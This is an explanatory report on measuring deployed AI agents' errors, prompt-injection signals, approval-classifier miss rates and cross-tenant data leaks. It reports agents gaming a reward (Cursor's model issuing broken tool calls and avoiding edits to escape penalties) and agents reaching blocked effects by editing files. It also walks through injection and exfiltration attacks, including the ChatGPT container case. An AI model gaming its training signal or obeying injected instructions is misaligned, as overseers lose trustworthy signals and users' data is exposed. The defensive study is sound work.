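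The denominator also matters in Anthropic's February 2026 study, which found that Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. But among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The two trends come from different groups, but both could occur in the same group if sessions became shorter. Interrupting 5% of turns in a 60-turn session means three interruptions, compared with about two for 9% of turns in a 20-turn session.

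The higher rate could mean that experienced users catch more errors. If Claude went wrong in 15% of turns for everyone, new users would catch a third of the errors and experienced users 60%. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would give them more errors to catch.

Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled over the same months that their interventions fell, so it is plausible that they intervened less because Claude's work improved. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure appears to cover all sessions. Employees may have needed to correct Claude less, watched it less closely, or both.

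### What real coding sessions show

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from over 700 public code repositories whose developers had opted in to logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7%, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that it had failed. An operator who counted only interruptions would have missed about nine in ten of these responses.

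People sometimes interrupt Claude before there is anything to undo. The tool call Claude uses to finish planning and ask to start work made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

The researchers also measured how much of the agents' code developers kept. They replayed every edit in order and compared the result with the code that the developer committed, or saved to the project. Of all the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% survived, or 65.4% excluding lines that the agent itself later replaced.

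Code survival is a weak measure of quality. When the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, 65.0% of its lines survived, compared with 55.9% when the developer wrote some of it too. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the higher survival rate may reflect less scrutiny by developers. A scanning tool also found 0.47 new potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote virtually all of the code, compared with 0.15 when the developer contributed. Two of the tool's rules produced 46% of its findings, so it's unclear how many were serious.

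Survival also depends on whose sessions the data include. It rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% in September, but over the same period the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The data also omit sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, which makes agents look better than they are. *AgentLogs* (2026) avoids that problem by including sessions whatever their outcome. Its 635,886 sessions come from GitHub's cloud agent, and developers didn't have to opt in.

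### Labelling corrections automatically

Users push back in ordinary sentences, so counting corrections requires reading their messages. Baumann and colleagues used a model to do this for 229,000 user prompts. On 100 messages labelled by experts, the model's labels for whether the user was pushing back were right 79% of the time. Two people labelling independently agreed on 94%.

That accuracy would be far too low for the support agent, because its corrections are rare. Suppose a labeller classifies 10,000 replies, one per run, of which 500 are corrections, and is right 79% of the time on both corrections and ordinary replies. It finds 395 of the corrections but also flags 1,995 of the 9,500 ordinary replies, so the measured correction rate is 24% instead of 5%. If the number of real corrections doubled, the measured rate would rise only to 27%.

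The operator can adjust for this by having people label a sample and measuring the labeller's recall and false positive rate. The corrected estimate is the reported rate minus the false positive rate, divided by recall minus the false positive rate. Here, (23.9% − 21%) / (79% − 21%) gives 5% again. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the measured false positive rate. If the sample had put that rate at 20%, the estimate would have been 6.6%.

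When a model searches logs for breakdowns, a second check can remove many false positives. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 20,574 coding sessions for breakdowns that developers had objected to, and it reported 29,896. They then had the model check each one against the conversation, and it rejected 46%. In some of the rejected cases, the behaviour hadn't bothered the developer. In others, the log didn't contain enough evidence that the agent was at fault. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% to be real.

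Tang and colleagues found about 0.05 breakdowns per user turn in command-line sessions, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 45.7% of turns, even though the two datasets overlap. The rates differ partly because Baumann and colleagues count it as pushback when a user changes their mind, for example by deciding to skip the tests. Tang and colleagues require evidence of a breakdown and treat several messages about it as one case. Because labelling instructions affect the rate, an operator who changes them has to relabel old conversations before comparing months.

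In Tang and colleagues' data, the gap between code editors and the command line also depends on whether breakdowns are counted per turn or per session. The rate per turn was 2.6 times as high in editors. Command-line sessions have more turns, so the gap per session is much smaller, at about 0.85 breakdowns in editors and 0.7 on the command line, as estimated from the published percentages.

### Estimating the errors nobody corrects

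Automatic labelling can't find corrections that people make silently. Tang and colleagues point out that developers may fix small coding errors themselves without mentioning them, so these errors look rarer in the logs than they are. Errors that nobody notices are a bigger problem. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls these invisible failures, and notes that the user may even thank the AI for a wrong answer.

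The correction rate is roughly the error rate multiplied by the chance that someone notices an error and acts on it. To separate the two, the operator has to check some runs that nobody corrected. Suppose a reviewer audits a random sample of 400 of the support agent's 9,500 uncorrected runs and finds that 24 (6%) were wrong. That implies about 570 missed errors in total. Adding the 500 corrected runs gives about 1,070 errors in 10,000 runs, an error rate of about 10.7%. People caught about 47% of those errors.

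The table shows what happens if the correction rate then falls from 5% to 3% even though the agent hasn't improved.

| | 5% corrected | 3% corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected runs | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong runs that nobody corrected | 570 | 770 |
| All wrong runs | 1,070 | 1,070 |
| Share of errors caught | 47% | 28% |
| Errors expected in an audit of 400 uncorrected runs | 24 | 32 |

With 24 errors in 400 audited runs, the true error rate among uncorrected runs could plausibly be from 4.1% to 8.8%. The overall error rate would then be between 8.9% and 13.3%, and the share of errors caught between 38% and 56%. A second audit of 400 runs would probably not reveal the decline in the table, because chance could easily explain the difference between 24 and 32 errors. The operator would need to audit about 2,700 runs each time to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline.

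The calculation counts every correction as a caught error, but people also step in when the agent hasn't made a mistake. If 100 of the 500 corrections were changes of mind, people caught 400 of 970 errors, or 41%. The operator can estimate how many corrections were warranted by also auditing a sample of corrected runs.

It also assumes that the auditor finds every error. The review *For the record*, which covers AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, so careful reviewers can catch most errors but not all. Omissions may be especially hard to spot. An auditor reading run 312 would probably notice a refund of the wrong amount, but might miss that the agent never offered a replacement the shop's policy required. A checklist of what each kind of run should contain would help.

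Finally, the audit has to wait until people have had time to complain. If shoppers usually report problems within two weeks, an audit of yesterday's runs will count many errors as missed even though someone would have corrected them later.

### Repeat contacts in customer service

Customers who don't object during a conversation may come back when they find that their problem wasn't solved. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service that compared chats involving an AI agent with chats handled entirely by people, and measured repeat contacts and customer ratings.

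| What happened in the AI agent's chat | Repeat contacts | Customer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A person took over because the problem was beyond the agent | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Software detected frustration or scepticism, and a person took over | 6 percentage points higher | 0.93 points lower |
| Nobody took over | No clear difference | Lower |

The table groups chats by what happened in them, so the rows may also differ in their customers and problems. Frustrated customers, for instance, may have had harder problems from the start. Still, the results suggest that an operator should record why a person took over, because an average across all takeovers would hide the difference between the first two rows.

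In chats that nobody took over, customers didn't come back noticeably more often, which is reassuring. The study attributes their lower ratings to the agent's communication style, not to unresolved problems. If so, counting every poor rating as an error would overestimate how often the agent fails. Counting only repeat contacts would underestimate it, because some customers give up and others never discover the error.

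### When output outgrows review

People can become less likely to notice an error simply because they have more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) per engineer. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

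Corrections barely changed. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly, and the share that the company merged drifted down from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues treat the merge rate as roughly flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

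Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

A stable reversal rate is therefore hard to interpret. If 2% of changes have a serious fault and people reverse half of those, the reversal rate is 1%. It would still be 1% if 4% had a serious fault and people reversed a quarter of those. The study doesn't show that this happened, and the automated reviewers may have caught faults that people would otherwise have found. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but caution that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code.

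Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the rest. Larger pull requests may explain some of the fall, since the same number of comments on twice as many lines halves the rate. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. In those cases, the lack of a correction is almost no evidence that the code was right.

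### When the rate becomes a target

People rewarded for a low correction rate can lower it by making corrections harder. The support agent's operator could hide the button that connects shoppers to a person, or discourage shops from reopening cases. The rate would then fall even if the agent made as many errors as before.

Training an agent on corrections can have a similar effect. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its Composer model on how users respond to it. In a test with real users, the newly trained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the training also rewarded avoiding penalties without doing better work. According to a summary by daily.dev, the model learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken tool calls. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) reports that it also began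 asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Edits fell sharply before Cursor noticed the problem and changed the reward.

A target doesn't always distort behaviour this way. Developers at He and colleagues' company could have met their target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. The count of merged pull requests was a fairly accurate measure of activity, but managers couldn't tell from it that human review was shrinking.

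The support agent's operator would do better to set a target for the audited error rate, and to have the audits done by someone who doesn't benefit from a low rate. The operator should also track how often the agent asks questions or leaves tasks unfinished. If corrections fall by 200 a month while questions rise by 1,000, the agent may simply be attempting less.

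## Which signals suggest that an agent has been given hostile instructions?

An agent can also go wrong because of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or an attachment, to divert it from its user's task. The attack can work because the software gives the model trusted instructions and outside content as a single text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications have no reliable way to keep the two apart.

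### Content, conduct and denials

An operator can look for three kinds of injection signal. A content signal is a detector's warning about something the agent has read. A conduct signal is an action that doesn't fit the request, such as a message to an unfamiliar address. A denial occurs when a rule or a classifier blocks an action. All three appear in this invented run, in which a shopper asks the support agent to change a delivery date.

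| Step | What happens | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_order` returns the shopper's order | None |
| 2 | `read_attachment` returns the text of a file the shopper forwarded | Content: a detector flags the text |
| 3 | `find_order` returns a different shopper's order | Conduct: unrelated to the request |
| 4 | The agent proposes a message to an address it has never used | Conduct: new destination after a sensitive read |
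| 4 | A classifier blocks the message | Denial |

The flag in step 2 means only that suspicious text arrived, and models usually ignore such text. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages containing real injections. The models complied at most 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and about 1% or less when its structure was intact.

The lookup in step 3 is also weak evidence by itself, because the agent may have mixed up two order numbers. The evidence is stronger when an agent reads flagged text and then does something the shopper never asked for, because the text may have caused the action. But if the agent had proposed the message before it opened the attachment, the attachment couldn't have been the cause.

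Conduct signals are harder to define for the support agent than for a coding agent. Claude Code's classifier treats the user's messages as the source of authority, but a shopper may be the attacker, so the operator has to compare the support agent's actions with the shop's rules as well as the shopper's request.

The agent may also report an injection. *CodeIPI*, a UK AI Security Institute test of coding agents, counts attacks that an agent explicitly flagged separately from those it only resisted. An operator could log such warnings as another content signal. The absence of a warning is only weak evidence that there was no injection, because an agent that has followed hostile instructions is unlikely to mention them.

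### Recording where content came from

The operator needs to give each piece of content an identifier when it enters the run, so that they can connect the message in step 4 with the attachment in step 2. The record for each piece should include the tool that returned it, who could have written it, the step in which it arrived and any detector's verdict. For each outward action, the operator should record the destination and where it first appeared. An address that appears only in a flagged attachment is much stronger evidence of hostile instructions than one that is also in the shop's customer list.

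Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system that records a similar link for commands run by coding agents. When a command prints output or tries to send data over the network, the system lists the relevant files that the same process had already read. In one case, a script that supposedly checked a project's dependencies had read a credentials file and then attempted outside connections. The list shows what the process could have sent, not necessarily what it did send. The system also records the type of any credential it finds, but never its value.

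The source labels have to stay attached when one agent passes work to another. If a subagent reads the attachment and returns a two-line summary without the attachment's identifier and flag, the main agent's later actions will appear to have no suspicious source. Claude Code addresses part of this problem by having its classifier review a subagent's actions before the main agent receives the results. If the classifier finds something wrong, the software adds a warning to the results but still delivers them.

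The classifier can't trace an action to its source, because Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and withholds tool results so that hostile text can't influence it directly. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, for example, the classifier can't distinguish a job number found in a query result from one the agent made up. The operator's log can preserve the tool results without passing them to the classifier, but any model that later analyses the log will be exposed to any hostile text in them and needs the same protection as the agent.

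### Why most content alerts are false

Most alerts from even a good detector will be false, because hostile content is rare. Suppose the support agent reads 4,000 tool results a day, or a million in 250 days, and 1 in 10,000 is hostile. The detector catches 95% of hostile results (its recall) and flags 0.4% of harmless ones (its false positive rate).

| | Hostile results flagged, of 100 | Harmless results flagged, of 999,900 | Share of alerts that are right |
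|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 4,000 | 2.3% |
| Detector and a second, independent signal | 86 | 40 | 68% |

Precision is the share of alerts that are right. It equals rp / (rp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of results that are hostile, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate. The detector produces about 16 alerts a day, but only one every two or three days is right, so few reviewers would keep reading them carefully.

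The second signal in the table has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Requiring both signals reduces the alerts to about one every two days, and most of them are correct. However, the operator then misses about 14 of the 100 hostile results instead of five, so alerts from only one signal are still worth storing for later investigation.

The number of content alerts is a poor measure of how many attacks arrive. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found 32% more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025. If the hostile content reaching the support agent grew by the same proportion, the detector would raise about 30 more alerts in 250 days. That is an increase of less than 1%, which a small change in how shoppers write could easily hide.

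The base rate could be much lower than 1 in 10,000. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for almost 4,000 known phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. At that rate, 0.2% of alerts from the detector in the example would be correct, compared with 15% of the cases where both signals fire. However, the search would have missed injections with unfamiliar wording, and agents don't read random web pages. A support agent, for example, is easy to send text to, and a person who wants an undeserved refund has a reason to target it.

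Searching for known phrases also finds many harmless texts. Of 27,860 matches in that web archive, 12,075 (43%) were real injections. The rest included tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Google describes an "overwhelming number of false positive detections" in its own scan, many of them from research and teaching material. In the support agent's messages, the search could instead flag ordinary requests, such as a shopper writing "please ignore my previous instructions and send it to my office", which is close to the most common wording of an attack.

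Some real injections are not attacks on the user. Across all their sources, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections. Many were meant to disrupt automated visitors, stop them from reusing a site's content or make them reveal that they were AI. Only 13 tried to extract data, but their main targets included customer-support agents. The operator should therefore record the action requested in the flagged text, because a request for customer records needs attention even if it is the only one in a thousand alerts.

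### When two signals fail together

The 68% in the example depends on assumptions that often fail. Each row of the next table changes one of them.

| What changes | Share of paired alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The second signal fires on 20% of the detector's false alarms, not 1% | 10% |
| Ten actions follow each flagged result, each with a 1% chance of looking suspicious | 18% |
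| The agent acts on only 5% of hostile results, and an alert is right only if it did | 9% |

The first change happens when the same harmless material triggers false alerts from both signals. A warehouse might email the agent a new courier's address and ask it to forward an order there. The detector flags the email because it contains instructions, and the conduct rule flags the agent for then writing to a new destination.

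The second change matters in long runs, because an agent that takes many actions after reading flagged text will eventually do something unusual by chance. The operator can use the source records to count only actions that use an address, an account number or an instruction from the flagged text, which removes most of the chance pairings of flagged text with unusual actions.

The last change is probably the most realistic, because models ignore most injections. The operator would see about 45 paired alerts in 250 days. Only about four would involve an agent that had followed hostile instructions, but reading 45 runs is far more practical than reading 4,095.

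Signals can also miss the same attacks. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and an independent second check misses 10%, only 0.5% get past both. If the second check instead misses half of the attacks that the detector missed, 2.5% get past both. An attack phrased like an ordinary business request could get past both because neither its text nor the resulting action would look strange.

Claude Code's auto mode combines two such checks. One scans tool results before the agent reads them, and the other is the action classifier. Anthropic argues that getting past both is much harder than getting past either one alone, because the classifier never sees the hostile text. Anthropic also acknowledges that an injection that takes over the agent might also get past the classifier.

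The first check also affects the results of the second. When the first check finds suspicious text, the software adds a warning to the agent's context, which should make the agent less likely to follow the text. If no suspicious conduct follows a flag, the flag may have been a false alarm, or the warning may have worked. To find out which, the operator would have to replay flagged runs in a test environment without the warning.

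### What the action classifier misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for the whole two-stage classifier. The first stage is a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking. In the slower second stage, the model reconsiders only the actions that the filter flagged, and reasons before deciding.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
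|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. An operator who builds a similar classifier could log the actions that the fast filter flags without blocking them. These flags, combined with a content signal, might reveal attacks that the full classifier allowed.

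Neither miss rate measures how well the classifier stops hijacked agents in real use. The 52 overreaching actions were ones that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out actions that nobody noticed. They also mostly tested the classifier on overeager agents, which Anthropic had tuned it to catch. The synthetic set is closer to what a data thief would attempt, but Anthropic generated it, and real attackers may choose actions that look less like theft.

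A classifier also can't block changes it never examines. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, using 128 requests for routine maintenance of computer systems that had a clear purpose but left the target, the extent or the risk vague. The agent made 253 changes, of which 36.8% were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. Readers can reconstruct the full breakdown from the study's percentages and the counts in Machine Heart's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

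| | Overreaching actions | Authorised actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Classifier allowed | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| Classifier never examined | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 overreaching actions (81%). Its classifier examined 91 of them and missed 64 (70%). It did not examine the other 51, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the total. When a command was missing, agents often edited a file to get the same effect.

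Ji and colleagues say that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their test also predates several improvements to auto mode, and it used another model, with human checks, to judge which actions were authorised. Anthropic exempts edits to project files because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions. That is reasonable for code, but it wouldn't apply to the support agent if a change to a shopper's delivery address overwrote the old one. The operator should report the classifier's miss rate alongside the share of data-changing actions it examined.

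Wu and colleagues tested auto mode again in October 2026, on 682 tasks in which a coding agent could cause harm. In 275 of them, the danger came from an injected instruction. With auto mode, the agent caused harm in 14.8% of all tasks, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. But it also completed fewer tasks safely, 44.0% compared with 57.4%.

That is a smaller benefit than Anthropic's figures might suggest, but the researchers didn't test Anthropic's product directly. They used auto mode's rules with a different company's model as the classifier and a third company's model as the agent. They also used different software when they ran the agent without approvals, which may explain part of the gap.

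Wu and colleagues' comparison with their own system, Caper, is better controlled because they ran both systems in Claude Code with the same models. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, and a model then decides whether to keep the effects. It reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on a second set of 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for did hidden damage. Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the second set, so independent tests might find a smaller gap.

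Their results suggest that an action's effects are a better conduct signal than its wording. In one task, the user asked for a routine database update, and the command that ran it also deleted three tables. The command looked harmless, but the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The support agent's operator can log how many records a tool changed and compare that number with the request. For example, a request to change a delivery date should alter one order.

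### What a zero in 720 attempts can establish

In August 2026, Anthropic published an evaluation of resistance to prompt injection that it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The evaluators prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and tried each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
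|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The zero success rate with auto mode is mainly evidence about the Claude models. They resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so it had hardly anything to stop. If the 0.09% success rate without auto mode covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The evaluation provides more evidence that Codex's automatic reviewer is useful, since the reviewer cut successful attacks by about two thirds.

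The comparison between companies has other limits. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. It also gave both products the same generic browser tools, which lacked the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But ten attempts at one scenario are likely to end the same way, so the number of scenarios matters more. If attacks could succeed in 4% of all such scenarios, a random set of 72 would still contain none of them about one time in 20. The 72 scenarios weren't a random sample of real attacks, so the 4% applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

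Determined attackers do better than fixed tests suggest. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which over 400 people found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models. Willison responded to Anthropic's result of zero by asking for more independent confirmation. Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relayed an outside researcher's claim that an attack worked against auto mode 80% of the time.

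Repeated testing is more useful than any single score. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks on recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across these and the attacks Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An operator who changes a detector should therefore rerun the old tests as well as the new ones.

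### How to read a denial rate

A denial rate counts attacks, overreach by the agent and false alarms together. Gusto, which makes payroll and other business software, found at least one auto mode denial in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without getting in the way of legitimate tasks.

False alarms alone could produce that figure. At Anthropic's false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial (1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.1). Gusto's classifier may have a different error rate, and false alarms tend to cluster in the same sessions, which would lower the share of sessions affected. One Gusto engineer said the denials he saw made sense, but without a breakdown by cause, we can't tell from the 10% how many dangerous actions the classifier stops.

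An agent that tries three versions of a blocked action produces three denials in one session. If a new model gives up after the first attempt, denials per action will fall even if just as many sessions include a denial. The operator should track both denials per action and the share of sessions with a denial, and count repeated attempts at the same action as one case.

Other records can help to separate the causes.

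| Cause of the denial | What the records tend to contain |
|---|---|
| Attack | Flagged content earlier in the run, and an action that uses something found only there |
| Overreach | No flagged content, and an action that serves the request but goes too far |
| False alarm | An action the shop's rules allow, often with similar denials at other shops or since a rule change |

Suppose 300 of the support agent's 10,000 runs in 20 days include a denial. A reviewer reads a random 100 of them and finds two attacks, 18 cases of overreach and 80 false alarms. That suggests about 240 false alarms among the 300, enough to justify correcting the rule behind them. The number of attacks is much less certain, because finding two in the sample is compatible with anything from two to about 20 among the 300 runs. If only 12 of the 300 runs had a denial after flagged content, the reviewer should read all 12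 as well as the random sample.

A blocked attack still needs follow-up because the agent acted on the hostile text, and the same text may have reached other runs where the classifier didn't block the attack. The operator can search all runs for the text's identifier or the destination given in it.

A fall in the denial rate is as ambiguous as a rise. There may be fewer attacks, or the operator may have loosened a rule. The agent may also have started making the same changes through a tool that the classifier doesn't examine. In that case, the share of data-changing actions that the classifier examines would also fall.

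## Where can one customer's data reach another customer?

Hostile instructions can get data out of an agent, but an ordinary software fault can also show one customer's data to another. Tenant isolation is the set of controls that prevent this. When the support agent works for shop 17, it should be able to read and change only that shop's data, even though all 50 shops share the same software, databases and model.

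### One request, nine shared parts

Suppose a shopper at shop 17 asks how long the refund for a broken lamp will take. The request may pass through nine components that the shops share. Most of the common faults in these components raise no error.

| Shared part | Usual fault | Does it raise an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Login and tenant identity | The software reuses a session or connection from another shop's request | Sometimes, if the leftover data has the wrong format |
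| Document search | The search has no filter for the shop | No; the results look relevant |
| Database tools | The query leaves out the shop, and the tool can read every shop's data | No; the query succeeds |
| Long-term memory | The software files notes under the shopper's email address alone | No; the agent seems well informed |
| Answer cache | The key contains the question but not the shop | No; the answer arrives faster than usual |
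| Provider's prompt cache | All shops use one account and one cache | No; only response times and token counts change |
| Fine-tuned model | The training data mixes several shops' conversations | No; the agent doesn't look anything up |
| File workspace | The software reuses a folder without emptying it | Rarely, if two files have the same name |
| Trace store | A search of the logs has no filter for the shop | No; it just finds more runs |

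A wrong identity is the most serious of these faults because the other controls depend on the identity being correct. If the software mistakenly identifies the shopper as a customer of shop 23, the search filter will work as designed and return shop 23's documents.

Database tools can expose one customer's data to another because, as Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent*, agents call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. The support agent's `find_order` tool may therefore have access to every shop's orders. If shops 17 and 23 both have an order 5512 and the query filters only by that number, the database may return the wrong shop's order.

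Long-term memory is the notes an agent saves for later sessions. A shopper who bought medical supplies from shop 23 might find that shop 17's agent has notes about the purchase. An answer cache stores finished answers so the software can reuse them without calling the model. If a shopper at shop 23 was the first to ask how long refunds take, shop 17's shoppers may get shop 23's answer.

An operator may fine-tune a model, which means training it further, for example on old conversations. The model could then repeat a detail from one shop's conversations to another shop's customer, and no search filter would stop it. A separate model for each shop would solve the problem, but Arceo and Narsing consider that too costly at scale. Leaving customers' details out of the training data is simpler.

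### Why a leak is hard to notice in an agent's answer

A leak can be harder to notice in an agent than in an ordinary web application, where a shopper who opens an order page and sees a stranger's name knows that something has failed. An agent rewrites what it reads. If its search returns shop 23's refund policy, it may tell a shopper at another shop that the money will arrive within 30 days, without naming a source. The shopper has no reason to doubt the answer, and shop 23 never learns that anyone read its policy.

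The agent may also read another shop's record without mentioning it, so the operator should count the runs in which another shop's data reached the model separately from those in which it reached the shopper. The first count is easy if every record a tool returns carries its owner's identifier. The second requires someone to compare the answer with the record, because a search for identical text won't find a paraphrase. The first count matters even if the second is zero, because the record stays in the conversation history and could appear in a later answer.

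### Three cases

The ChatGPT fault of March 2023 predates most agents, but it shows how a reused connection can leak data. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the company cached user information in Redis, a fast data store, which its software accessed through a shared pool of connections. If a user's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the response stayed in the connection and the next, unrelated request received it. This usually caused a server error, but if the leftover data happened to match the expected format, the software accepted it as valid.

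At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over the next nine hours, the fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes that other people actually saw the data of far fewer subscribers. Some users also saw the titles of strangers' conversations. They could recognise the problem because the titles appeared in a list, and Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI*, says that users reported it that day. Most of the failures raised errors, so a sudden increase in cache errors might have given an earlier warning.

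Asana, which makes project-management software, had a longer exposure in 2025. On May 1 it released an MCP server that let customers connect AI models to their projects. A bug in the server could have let users see other organisations' task details, project information, comments and uploaded files (Security Boulevard, *SaaS Security Alert*, 2025). UpGuard (2025), a security company that quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports that the bug appears to have been in the first release. Asana found it on June 4, about five weeks after the release, and took the server offline.

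Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. That figure probably counts the customers at risk, because Asana notified every customer with a user who had used the server. Asana had no indication that anyone had viewed another customer's data. UpGuard's account doesn't explain the coding fault or how Asana discovered it. Customers also had little chance of discovering the problem themselves. The status entries in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) describe "maintenance" on June 5 and first mention a bug on June 16.

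TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a more recent case, in which Check Point Research demonstrated a weakness by passing data between ChatGPT accounts. There are no known victims. ChatGPT's agent runs code in containers, isolated workspaces that can't communicate with those of other accounts. But every container could reach the same internal server for software packages. A container could attach text to a package on that server, and another account's container could then read it.

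To exploit this, an attacker had to get the victim to open a prompt or a shared conversation that told the agent to check the server. The agent found further instructions there, read the victim's email through a connected Gmail account, and left the contents on the server for the attacker, all while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has since closed this path. TechRadar doesn't say how long it had been open. An operator who monitored only messages to outside addresses would have missed the theft, because the data went to an internal service that the agent was allowed to use.

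### Access checks outside the model

The main safeguard is to have software outside the model decide what the agent can read. An instruction in the prompt, such as "use only shop 17's documents", is much weaker because the model may misapply it or follow a hostile instruction instead.

Document search illustrates the problem well. A search engine ranks documents by relevance, and another shop's refund policy may be the closest match to a question about refunds. Arceo and Narsing define a secure search as one that returns the set

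{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where D is the shared collection, d a document, q the query, θ the minimum relevance, u the user and P the access policy. The second condition is the one that an ordinary search leaves out.

Their design enforces tenant isolation in two layers. The software labels each document with its owner when it arrives. At each search, it applies attribute-based access control (ABAC), which allows access only if the user's attributes, such as team or project, match the document's. All tenants can share the third layer, the model, because it receives only permitted documents.

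Arceo and Narsing tested this with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. They tested four versions of the agent, running its loop on either the client (the tenant's side) or the server, with access checks on or off. They gave each version 300 queries from one tenant about another's documents, and 90 prompt injections.

| Where the loop ran | Access checks | Cross-tenant queries that leaked | Injections that leaked |
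|---|---|---|---|
| Client or server | Off | 98–100% | 80% on the client, 62% on the server |
| Client or server | On | 0% | 0% |

A query counted as a leak if the search returned any of another tenant's text, whether or not the model repeated it. The queries deliberately asked for other tenants' documents, so the 98–100% leak rate doesn't predict how often a shopper's ordinary question would cause a leak.

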